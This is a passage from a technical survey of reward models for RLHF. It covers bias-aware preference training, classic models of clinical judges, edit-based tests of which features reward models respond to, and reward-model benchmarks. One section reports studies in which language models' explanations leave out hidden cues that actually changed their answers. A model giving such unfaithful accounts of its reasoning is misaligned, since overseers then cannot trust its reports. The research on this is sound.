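If researchers can tell which choices are biased, they can reduce their influence. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let the consistency parameter $\beta$ vary from one choice to the next. A language model estimates the probability $D$ that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the training procedure sets

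$$\beta = \sigma(k(\theta - D))$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ controls how sharply $\beta$ falls as $D$ rises past it. A choice with $\beta$ near zero has almost no effect on the reward model.

This training experiment used simulated labels and no new human participants. The researchers used questions designed to trigger known biases, each with a sound answer and a biased one. They marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to train a language model. On the larger data set, the language model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time before training, about 1.7% after training with fixed values of $\beta$, and 67.6% after training with the variable $\beta$.

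The design makes a fixed $\beta$ fail, because biased labels outnumber the others three to one. For a single pair with that ratio, the fitted margin favors the sound answer only if sound labels have more than three times the $\beta$ of biased ones. The two kinds can't be told apart from the labels alone, so the bias detector has to distinguish them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the detector supplies the normative assumption.

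The method therefore works only as well as the detector. For the 21 types of bias it recognized more than 85% of the time, the share of sound answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with the fixed $\beta$. For the four types it recognized less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also added noise to the detector's estimates and found that the resulting values of $\beta$ still helped more than they harmed on average, but did not retrain the language model with those values. The experiment also does not show how a detector would perform on ordinary preferences, where people may disagree about whether liking a warm or detailed answer is a mistake.

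### Models of clinical judges

Psychologists built models that imitate human judges decades before reward models existed. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, modeled a judge's ratings as a weighted sum of the information the judge had seen. In one example, two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then did so again several days later. One judge's two sets of ratings correlated 0.876, while the weighted sum correlated 0.948 with that judge's ratings. After a standard correction for the judge's inconsistency, the second correlation was slightly over 1, so the weighted sum captured nearly all the consistent variation in the ratings. For the other judge, it missed about 18% of the consistent variation.

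Hoffman warned that accurate prediction does not reveal how a judge thinks, because different formulas can give the same answers. When $X + Y$ is positive, for example, it equals $\sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$. He borrowed the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two crystals can have the same chemical formula but different structures.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, then asked whether such a model could be more accurate than the judge it imitates. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, 861 patients seemed from their scores on a personality test. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of 11 test scores to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' diagnoses, then compared the ratings and the models' predictions with those diagnoses. The average correlation was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their models, and 86% of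 the models were more accurate than their own psychologist. When he fitted the models to a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, 79% still were.

Goldberg explained the result with two equations:

$$r_{\text{model}} = G R_e$$

$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1 - R_e^2}\sqrt{1 - R_s^2}$$

$R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of test scores predicts the diagnosis, and $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. $G$ is the correlation between those two weighted sums. $C$ measures whether the judge also notices something valid that a weighted sum misses. On average, $R_e$ was about 0.46, $R_s$ 0.77, $G$ 0.68 and $C$ 0.08. Departing from their own weighted sums lowered the psychologists' correlation with the diagnosis by about 0.07, and their additional insight raised it by about 0.05, so the models of the psychologists predicted the diagnosis slightly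 better than the psychologists did.

Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists raised the correlation to 0.35, and a model of that average did no better, at 0.33. To see why, suppose ratings consist of four unrelated parts, with variances of 1 for real value, 0.25 for shared bias, 0.25 for personal differences and 1 for momentary noise.

| Source of the ratings | Errors that remain | Correlation with real value |
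|---|---|---|
| One judge | Shared bias, personal differences, noise | 0.63 |
| Perfect model of that judge | Shared bias, personal differences | 0.82 |
| Average of 29 judges | Shared bias, a little of the rest | 0.88 |
| Perfect model of the average | Shared bias, a trace of personal differences | 0.89 |
| Average of unlimited judges | Shared bias | 0.89 |

A model of one judge removes that judge's noise. Averaging across judges removes both noise and personal differences, which leaves little for a model of the average to remove. Neither modeling nor averaging removes bias that the judges share. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser, who wrote in a 1965 book that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will also weight it wrongly. A later article, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, extended the case for simple formulas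 to ones that weight every piece of information equally.

### A reward model can be worse than its raters

A reward model pools many raters' choices and smooths them into a consistent rule, so it could predict the judgment the developer wants better than a typical rater does. This advantage is less certain for a neural network than for a formula with 11 weights, because a network can memorize the noise. Goldberg saw a mild version of this problem. At one hospital, all 29 models beat their psychologists when he used all 200 patients, but when he fitted the models to only 33 patients and tested them on the rest, 62% did.

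A reward model that removes all the noise can still do worse than its raters if they share a bias. Suppose the model learns the pooled vote shares perfectly, and the developer always picks the higher-scoring response. In each row below, A is the response that most raters would prefer if they made no mistakes.

| Pair | One rater chooses A | The developer chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 80% truly prefer A, 10% flips | 74% | Always |
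| 80% truly prefer A, A is shorter, length bias | 71% | Always |
| 55% truly prefer A, A is shorter, length bias | 43% | Never |

On the last pair, individual raters still choose A 43% of the time because their choices vary. The model turns their slight preference for the longer response into a fixed rule, so the developer gets the wrong response every time. Held-out votes from the same raters would not expose the error, since the longer response gets 57% of those too. Goldberg could judge his models only because he had the patients' diagnoses. A developer could get a comparable standard for chatbot responses by editing the two to equal length without changing their content and asking new raters to choose again.

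## Testing whether the model responds to the same features as raters

A reward model can predict held-out choices well while scoring responses by features that raters don't care about. This happens when those features correlate with ones they do care about, as length did with warmth in the earlier example, or when a response's style reveals which language model wrote it. To find out which feature the reward model responds to, a researcher has to change one feature and keep the others the same.

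### Changing one feature and asking people again

The test has four steps.

1. Collect responses to a range of prompts and pair each with a rival response of similar quality.
2. Edit each response to change one feature, such as turning a paragraph into a bulleted list.
3. Ask one group of new raters to choose between the original and the rival, and another group to choose between the edited version and the same rival.
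4. Compare the change in the raters' choices with the change in the reward model's predictions.

Suppose a researcher does this for 100 prompts, with 20 votes on each version. For simplicity, every prompt gives the same result.

| | Original chosen over rival | List version chosen over rival | Change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 50% | 55% | 5 points | 0.20 |
| Reward model | 52% | 73% | 21 points | 0.91 |

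With 2,000 votes per version, the raters' change has a margin of error of about 3 points, so sampling error can't explain the gap. The reward model's shift was 0.91, which is 0.71 more than the raters' shift of 0.20. A test on only the original responses would have missed this difference, because the model's prediction of 52% was very close to the raters' 50%. A reward model can also fail to respond to something that people value, as it would have if the list had raised the raters' share to 70% but left the prediction at 52%.

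Log-odds are a better scale than probabilities, which barely change once a preference is strong. For the same reason, the rival should be about as good as the original.

The researcher could instead show raters the original and edited versions side by side. This needs only about a quarter as many votes for the same precision, but raters can then easily spot the edit and guess what the study is about.

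### How imperfect edits mislead

It is hard to change only one feature of a text. The main problems are these.

| Problem | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The edit changes something else | A language model that rewrites the tone also fixes typos | Rewrite both versions |
| The side effect depends on the direction of the edit | Adding detail makes an answer longer, and removing it makes it shorter | Match the lengths afterwards |
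| The edit changes the substance | Technical wording introduces an error | Have an expert check the facts |
| The edited text is odd | A condolence message becomes a numbered list | Drop edits that readers find unnatural |
| The feature is vague | "More helpful" could mean clearer or more complete | State exactly what to change |

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a remedy for the first problem. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 for a positive tone and 0.4 for correct spelling, and the original responses contain typos. If a language model makes a negative response positive and also fixes its typos, the score rises by 0.7. If it makes a positive response negative and fixes the typos, the score still rises by 0.1, which suggests that the reward model penalizes a positive tone. *RATE* has the language model rewrite the response a second time to restore the original tone,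 then compares the two rewrites. Both now have correct spelling, so the difference is 0.3 in either direction.

Reber and colleagues prove that this works if the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on the direction of the edit and their effect on the score is additive. The first condition fails for features like detail, because adding detail tends to lengthen the response. Their study measures only reward models. To extend it to people, a researcher has to show raters the same rewritten pairs that the model scores. The results then apply to text that a language model has polished.

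### Five features with new human votes

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came close to the full test. They used double rewriting to exaggerate five features of responses: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, three people chose between the plainer and the exaggerated version in each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority votes with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, and with the verdicts of three general language models used as judges.

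For jargon and vagueness, the reward models chose the exaggerated version much more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. For lists, which both the models and people strongly preferred, they disagreed on only about 15%. For agreement with the user, the reward models and people chose the exaggerated version about equally often but disagreed on many individual pairs. The language models acting as judges chose the version that agreed more with the user 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

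Averaged over all features and models, the disagreement rate was 39.4%. The paper calls this miscalibration, but the rate compares verdicts rather than probabilities, and the human verdicts are noisy because each rests on only three votes. If people truly split 60–40 on every pair, even a model that always picked the more popular version would disagree with 35% of the three-vote majorities. The difference between how often people and how often models chose the exaggerated version is more informative, because noise in single pairs partly averages out.

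The Skywork data contain a weaker version of the jargon preference. When only one response in a pair used jargon, it was the recorded choice 54.4% of the time. Those responses may also have shown more expertise, so the choices don't show that anyone liked the jargon itself. The new raters, who saw jargon added to otherwise similar text, mostly did not like it. This suggests that the reward models learned a correlation in the data as if it were a preference. The evidence is not conclusive, because the new raters did not label the training data and may have had different tastes from the people who did.

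Fine-tuning on additional pairs in which the exaggerated version was labeled worse cut the average gap between model and human preference rates from 20.5 to 10.0 points. But if raters like lists, labeling every list as worse would train the model away from their preferences, so a developer who wants to model raters should use this method carefully.

### Simulated players whose choices depend on rewards

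Psychologists face a similar problem when they use neural networks to study human choices. They may fit a network to people's choices, remove some information from its input, and measure how much worse it predicts. If the predictions hardly change, they may conclude that people hardly used that information. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) tests this inference on simulated players whose decision rules are known. The players perform gambling tasks called bandit tasks, and the experiment includes no reward models or human participants.

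In the first task, a player chooses 200 times among four slot machines whose average payouts drift. After each choice, the player moves their estimate of that machine's value part of the way towards the latest payout. Choices depend on these estimates and on a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice, and Xie varied the weight on each. With all the weight on the estimates, the player picks the machine with the highest estimate 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time.

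Xie trained a GRU (a type of recurrent network) and a transformer from scratch on the choices of 1,000 simulated players per weight, and fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on the same data. For 250 new players, Xie kept each player's choices but replaced the payouts with another player's, and measured how much worse each network predicted the choices. Xie also gave the true decision rule the same altered histories. The results below are for players whose choices depend only on rewards.

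| Predictor | Log loss with real payouts | Increase with replaced payouts | Response error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0.356 | 2.067 | 0 |
| Llama | 0.392 | 0.194 | 0.539 |
| GRU | 0.412 | 0.458 | 0.501 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.084 | 0.592 |

Log loss is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and random guessing would give a loss of 1.386. Replacing the payouts raised the true rule's loss by 2.067 nats, so the probability it assigned to the player's actual choice typically fell by a factor of about eight. The networks' losses rose by only 0.084 to 0.458 nats. The transformer's rose the least, and the probability it assigned to the actual choice typically fell by about 8%. Rewards were the only thing that mattered to these players, but a researcher who saw only the transformer's results would conclude that rewards barely mattered.

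The networks could predict choices without the payouts because past choices contain much of the same information. A player who has chosen the third machine ten times in a row has probably been winning on it and will probably choose it again. A version of Llama trained without payouts still reached a log loss of 0.475. Xie leaves open whether the networks infer the rewards from the choices or use some other pattern.

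The last column of the table measures whether each network's predictions change in the same way as the true rule's:

$$\text{response error} = \text{average of } \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\Delta p(a) - \Delta o(a)\right|$$

Here $\Delta p(a)$ is the change in the network's probability for machine $a$ after the payouts are replaced, and $\Delta o(a)$ is the change in the true rule's probability. A simple two-parameter learning model predicted the choices worse than any of the networks, with a log loss of 0.556, but its response error was smaller, at 0.407, perhaps partly because it updates its estimates in the same way as the simulated players.

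Simple models don't always have this advantage. In a second task, players searched a grid of 25 squares in which neighboring squares had similar payouts. Replacing the payouts worsened the true rule's predictions by 1.504 nats and the networks' predictions by between 0.015 and 0.715, so the networks again reacted too little. But Llama beat the simple model on both prediction and response error. Xie fine-tuned Llama only once for each condition, so small differences involving it may not be reliable.

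The size of the effect also depends on the edit. In a separate check on the slot-machine task, giving the true rule another player's payouts worsened its predictions by 2.060 nats, but setting every payout to 50 worsened them by only 1.043 nats, so no single measure of how much rewards matter is correct. A fair comparison has to make the same change for both the model and the true rule. For reward models, this means giving raters and the model the same edited text.

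### The dispute over Centaur

These results bear on a dispute about Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on people's choices in many psychology experiments. They said in 2025 that it could "predict and capture" human cognition. The same year, Xie and Zhu argued that Centaur may have learned a shortcut, relying on patterns in people's earlier choices instead of on the task. Xie reports that Oh and Gobet have since found that the information such models use varies from task to task.

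The slot-machine results support the critics' general point, because a network's accurate predictions did not show that it responded to rewards as the players did. If Centaur predicts well without the rewards, critics might argue that people ignored them, but the same results show that this doesn't follow. The results also don't show that Centaur itself takes shortcuts, since Xie fine-tuned the original Llama on one task at a time and did not test Centaur.

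A better test would change the payouts while people are playing, then compare the change in their choices with the change Centaur predicts. The simulations can't substitute for this test because they replay old choices with new payouts, and real players would have chosen differently once the payouts changed.

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (2025) compares how people and language models respond to a speaker's goals in polite speech. In an earlier experiment, people chose what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake if the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues gave language models similar goals and fitted the same cognitive model to both sets of answers. The goals shifted the language models' answers in consistent ways, but more strongly than they shifted people's. Fitting one cognitive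 model to both sets can therefore show whether people and language models react equally to a change in goal, which measuring accuracy on a fixed set of answers would not.

### Whether a bias belongs to the model or its raters

Unless we compare a reward model with its raters, we can't tell whether a bias in the model is an error or an accurate record of their bias. Length is the best-known example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a language model told to prefer longer responses reproduces about 57% of human choices on the comparison site Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM. A reward model that represents those people accurately should therefore somewhat favor longer responses in ordinary pairs. The paper also cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length, so we can't infer how much raters liked length from a language model's long answers.

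*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) looked for biases in ten reward models by having each one score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or part of a word, and each model scored roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them. One model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", while another from the same developer put "freedom" first. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers accounted for how positive each word is, this still held for five of the ten models, and for eight when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

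To compare reward models with humans, the researchers used data from a website where about 12,500 people had compared pairs of things, people and concepts taken from Wikipedia. The average rank correlation between these people and a reward model was 0.29, which means they ordered a random pair of items the same way about 65% of the time. Two reward models agreed on the order about 78% of the time.

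The comparison was unmatched because the website's users had not supplied the reward models' training data, saw pictures, and answered a different question, "Which do you rank higher?" They ranked "Universe" first, while the models on average ranked it about 320th. Someone could easily rank the universe above hope and still think "hope" is the better answer to a chatbot user's question.

More worryingly, users ranked "Black people" at about 203 out of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it at about 6,591 on average. The researchers suspect that references to identity groups appear mostly in unsafe or rejected responses in the training data. In a matched test, raters would compare ordinary responses that differ only in which group they mention.

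In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) identified some of the model's own bias without new human choices. They trained reward models from two language models, Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. The Llama versions gave relatively high ranks to words about personal achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma versions to words about relationships, such as "friends". The raters' choices can't explain this difference because they were the same for both. The original language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to these words.

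The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant. In the researchers' experiments, about 100,000 preference pairs removed most of it. That may not be enough for other language models or other values. Reward models based on Qwen, a third language model, still differed from those based on the other two after that many pairs. Two reward models from another group still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that group's training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

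The study had no human comparison, so it doesn't show which reward model is closer to the raters. But a difference between two models' scores sets a minimum for their errors. If one model gives "freedom" a margin of 1 over "love" and the other gives it a margin of −1, at least one of them is wrong by 1 or more, whatever the raters think. A developer can run this check on any feature by training reward models from two language models on the same data and comparing how their scores change under the same edits. Even if the scores match, both models may share a bias.

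Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with the opinions of different groups of people, using data that included PRISM and a set of US public opinion surveys covering 60 groups. Elle gave each model a question with every possible answer, converted the scores into probabilities, and measured how close these were to the shares of people who gave each answer. On PRISM, overall alignment ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending mainly on the reward model. The order of the groups by alignment was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the US surveys. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Describing a group in the prompt did little to bring the scores closer to that group's opinions.

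These are real human answers to the same questions, but they don't come from the models' own raters, and choosing a survey answer is different from judging a chatbot's response. The alignment scores are also hard to interpret because models that barely distinguish between answers can score well. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose the first, second, third and fourth of four ordered answers. On Elle's measure for such questions, a model that gives each answer 25% has an alignment of 0.83, while a model that puts all its probability on the most popular answer has only 0.67. Any model with flat predictions could therefore appear to represent a group better when the group's members disagree more. Comparing each result with that of a model that gives every answer equal probability would show how much of the pattern this explains.

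### Sound rationales and later training results

Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write an explanation before choosing between two responses. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these explanations help predict how well a reward model works in training. They first compared two models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each one to train the same language model. Qwen3-14B improved its results, but RRM-32B eventually made them worse.

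RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differed more in their explanations than in their choices. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with an unsound rationale, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues therefore counted a choice as a success only if it was correct and its rationale was sound. On this measure, RRM-32B scored 31% and Qwen3-14B 44%.

This stricter score tracked later training results much better than accuracy did. The first two columns of figures below show the published correlations. RRM-32B has a large influence on them because it had ordinary accuracy but very poor training results. The last two columns show the correlations for the other six reward models, calculated from their published scores.

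| Benchmark | Accuracy | Accuracy with sound rationale | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Accuracy with sound rationale, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The stricter score is still better when RRM-32B is excluded, but by much less. Six or seven models are too few for precise correlations. More capable models also tend to write sounder rationales, so general ability may explain part of the result.

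Changing the training provides better evidence. Lai and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-14B to choose correctly and another to also give sound rationales for its choices. The second was about as accurate as the first or better on all three benchmarks, and the language model trained with it had a higher average score than the one trained with the first (61.7 versus 59.4).

Here, a "sound" explanation is one that matches a reference rationale. Gemini 3 Pro, a general language model, both wrote the rationales and judged the matches. Its judgments agreed well with people's, but the check covered only 53 cases. For two of the benchmarks, Gemini was given the preferred response and had to infer why it was better. The references reflect reasons that people gave only for HelpSteer3, where Gemini summarized human raters' comments. *Judging the Justification* (2026) instead assesses whether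 an explanation gives valid, well-supported reasons, without using reference rationales, but a valid reason for a choice may not be what caused it.

### Testing what a rationale leaves out

Lai and colleagues give an example in which a user froze during a presentation. A reward model selects response A because of its bulleted list, while the reference rationale for choosing A is its empathy. We can find out which feature affected the model's choice by editing A and repeating the comparison many times.

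| Version of A | Share of runs that choose A |
|---|---|
| Original | 90% |
| List turned into prose, same words | 88% |
| Sympathetic sentences removed, list kept | 45% |

In this case, the choice depended far more on empathy, the feature in the reference, than on the list, even though the rationale mentioned only the list. A rationale can also cite empathy when the choice depends on the list. Scoring the rationale alone would misjudge both cases.

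We have good reason to expect such mismatches. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews experiments in which hidden cues changed language models' answers but the models' explanations did not mention them. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale is evidence only that a model can write one. Training on rationales may not solve the problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores explanations receives only the text, not the computation behind it, so it can favor a convincing explanation over an accurate one.

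Raters' own explanations are a poor standard too, as Wu's choice-blindness experiment showed. A safer test is to edit the responses in the same way for the raters and the reward model, then compare how their preferences change. If removing the sympathetic sentences lowers the raters' preference for response A from 85% to 50%, and the reward model's from 90% to 45%, both respond strongly to sympathy, even if the raters say they liked the advice and the model's rationale mentions only the list.

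## What current reward model benchmarks measure

Developers usually compare reward models on public benchmarks and rarely ask raters to judge edited responses. Each benchmark supplies prompts, two or more responses to each prompt, and a label for the best response. A reward model earns a point when it gives that response the highest score. The meaning of the point depends on where the label came from. Only one of the six benchmarks discussed here contains labels that people made by choosing between responses, and those labels cover only part of the benchmark.

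### Where the labels come from

| Source of the label | Where it occurs | Why the labelled response counts as better |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable correctness | The correctness half of PPE; JudgeBench; Math and Precise Instruction Following in RewardBench 2 | It matches a known answer or passes a check |
| Designed contrast | RM-Bench; Personalized RewardBench; Focus and Ties in RewardBench 2 | The benchmark's makers arranged for the others to be worse |
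| A language model's judgment | RMB; Factuality in RewardBench 2 | One or more language models judged it better |
| Human choice | The preference half of PPE | A user voted for it |

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), tests reward models against both human votes and verifiable answers. The votes are 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 users of the site Chatbot Arena. The correctness half uses 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, with 32 responses to each from a single language model. A program checked every response. The reward model has to find correct answers among wrong ones from the same language model, so it can't succeed by recognising which responses came from a stronger model.

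JudgeBench also tests for correct answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* notes that JudgeBench was designed for language models acting as judges, though developers now use it for reward models too. The benchmark is hard, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the best reward model in May 2025 scored 64.3%, though newer models have probably passed that.

RMB covers far more everyday uses, with 25,845 test cases from 49 kinds of application according to *Reason Only When Needed* (2026). But *WorldPM* (2025) reports that GPT-4 did most of the annotation and people then verified its labels. A high RMB score therefore shows agreement with GPT-4, but not necessarily with human raters. RMB has a pairwise part and a best-of-N part, in which the reward model must score the best response above all the others. The gap between two models can differ between the parts. On the safety and code cases reported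 in *RM-OPD* (2026), the reward model RM-R1 scored 78.9% on pairs, against 77.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the general language model it was built from. On best-of-N the gap was much wider, with RM-R1 at 65.4% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 59.7%.

These benchmarks are still in use. Wang and colleagues tested their reward model on RewardBench 2, PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench in September 2026, and *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (October 2026) uses three of them. RewardBench 2 succeeded RewardBench, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* calls no longer relevant for the strongest reward models. The best ones had scored above 95% on it, and some of its labels came from GPT-4, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. RewardBench prompts had also leaked into training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers of the Skywork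 preference data removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with the benchmark.

Papers still report the old benchmark, RewardBench. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) compares reward models on both RewardBench and RM-Bench. A Skywork model with 27 billion parameters has the top RewardBench score, 93.8%, but scores 67.3% on RM-Bench, where the best model scores 75.7%.

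### How RewardBench 2 works

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased messages from real chatbot users, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models both judge it accurate |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | A program confirms that it obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
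| Math | 183 | It matches the most common answer from several models, and a person has checked it |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as a written policy requires |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the actual prompt, while its rivals answer altered versions |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several right answers to a simple question |

Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score in the published results, 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on Precise Instruction Following.

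The Ties domain comes closest to testing the size of score differences. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", to which "red" and "green" are equally good answers. Part of the Ties score depends on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers.

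| Red | Green | Brown (incorrect) | Correct answers on top? | Gap to incorrect larger than spread among correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes, 1.6 against 0.4 |
| 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Yes | No, 0.2 against 1.8 |
| 30 | 26 | 10 | Yes | Yes, 16 against 4 |

The model in the second row has a strong, unjustified preference for red that an ordinary accuracy test would miss. But the score depends only on relative gaps, so it doesn't test calibration. If the rewards are read as Bradley-Terry scores, the first row implies that 60% of raters would choose red over green and the last row implies 98%, yet both pass. Some researchers leave the domain out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, does so because the domain doesn't fit a format in which the judge picks one best response.

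Malik and colleagues test for correct answers instead of preferences because benchmarks based on human or model preferences involve "subjectivity in the preferences they prescribe as optimization targets", while an objective standard avoids favouring the tastes of particular groups. For the same reason, they left out safety topics on which people disagree about what a model should do. For Precise Instruction Following, they took all four responses to a prompt from the same language model, because it is unclear whether a poor response that meets the constraint is better than a good one that breaks it.

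Some labels still depend on judgment. In one Safety example, a user wants to build a homemade tattoo gun, and only a refusal counts as correct, though many reasonable people would prefer instructions with a warning about infection. In Coyne's terms, this benchmark treats the label as an extension of the developer's own standards.

The Factuality labels have a different weakness because they depend on GPT-4o's judgment of which responses were accurate. Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of cases where Claude disagreed. They found that, starting from the same language model, a reward model trained on the Tulu data set scored 74.3% on Factuality, while one trained on Skywork's data scored 62.9%. But GPT-4o also made the preference labels in the Tulu data, so part of the 11-point advantage could come from learning GPT-4o's view of what is accurate, including any mistakes that Claude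 shares.

### Style against substance in RM-Bench

RM-Bench takes prompts from the original RewardBench and pairs a correct response with one that contains a subtle error. It then varies the style of both. The correct response is more elaborate than the incorrect one in the easy condition, matches its style in the normal condition, and is less elaborate in the hard condition. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) collects RM-Bench results for many reward models.

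| Skywork-Reward-V2 model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% | 33.3 |
| 4 billion | 92.1% | 84.7% | 67.9% | 24.2 |
| 8 billion | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 |

The last column shows how much style affects the verdict when correctness stays the same. All four models do about equally well when style points to the right answer, but the larger ones do much better when it doesn't. This comparison tests sensitivity to a specific feature, and an average score would hide most of that sensitivity.

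*Patterning in Practice* also trained its own reward model, which scored 42.4% in the hard condition, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A method for making the model less responsive to style raised that score to 52.6%, but the score in the easy condition fell from 87.6% to 82.0%. The average rose by less than two points.

RM-Bench doesn't compare reward models with human raters, so it can't show whether a reward model responds to style more than raters do. If 60% of raters would pick the polished wrong answer on some hard pair, a reward model that accurately predicts the majority choice will be marked wrong on that pair. The scoring is based on the rule that style should never outweigh correctness, which is sensible for training a chatbot but isn't evidence of what people choose.

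### Accuracy on subjective choices

If benchmarks of correct answers also measured how well reward models predict people's choices, models with very different benchmark scores should also differ widely in how well they predict those choices. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven reward models in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*. They used 10,794 votes from Chatbot Arena's platform on creative or everyday requests that needed no technical accuracy. Two annotators reviewed 50 of the response pairs people had voted on and found both responses acceptable in over 92% of them, so these choices are mostly matters of taste.

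The accuracy figures come from held-out votes in the larger collection, although the paper says the comparison is on DailyBench, its set of 522 everyday prompts.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Subjective choices |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 68.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.8% | 62.1% |
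| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-RM-RB2 | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 64.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 59.0% | 62.3% |

The models' scores span 25 points on RewardBench 2 but less than nine on subjective choices. The last model in the table scores almost 13 points below the older Skywork model on RewardBench 2, yet the two score the same on people's votes. Jia and colleagues conclude that people have no unified preference on subjective requests, and that other tests are needed alongside tests of correctness.

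The comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because the two scales differ. Guessing scores about 25% on most of RewardBench 2 and 50% on the votes, and nobody can predict single votes on matters of taste with close to 100% accuracy. If the noise ceiling on the votes were 75%, the models would be 40% to 75% of the way from guessing to that ceiling, a substantial spread. The two columns have a correlation of 0.82, but this is mostly due to the three newest Skywork models. Among the other four, those with higher RewardBench 2 scores do not predict people's choices better. The votes are also public, so newer models may have trained on some of them.

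Results from Wang and colleagues also support this. Starling-RM-34B scores lower than Eurus-RM-7B on RewardBench 2 (45.5% versus 58.1%) but predicts PPE's human votes better (62.8% versus 59.6%).

Results from Malik and colleagues similarly suggest that RewardBench 2, which tests correctness, and PPE's human votes, which record preference, agree mainly on which reward models are terrible. The researchers ran 17 of their own reward models on several benchmarks, and RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy on PPE's human votes. But three of the 17 were deliberately bad models trained on reversed preferences. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.46, which is a rough figure because it is based on only 14 models.

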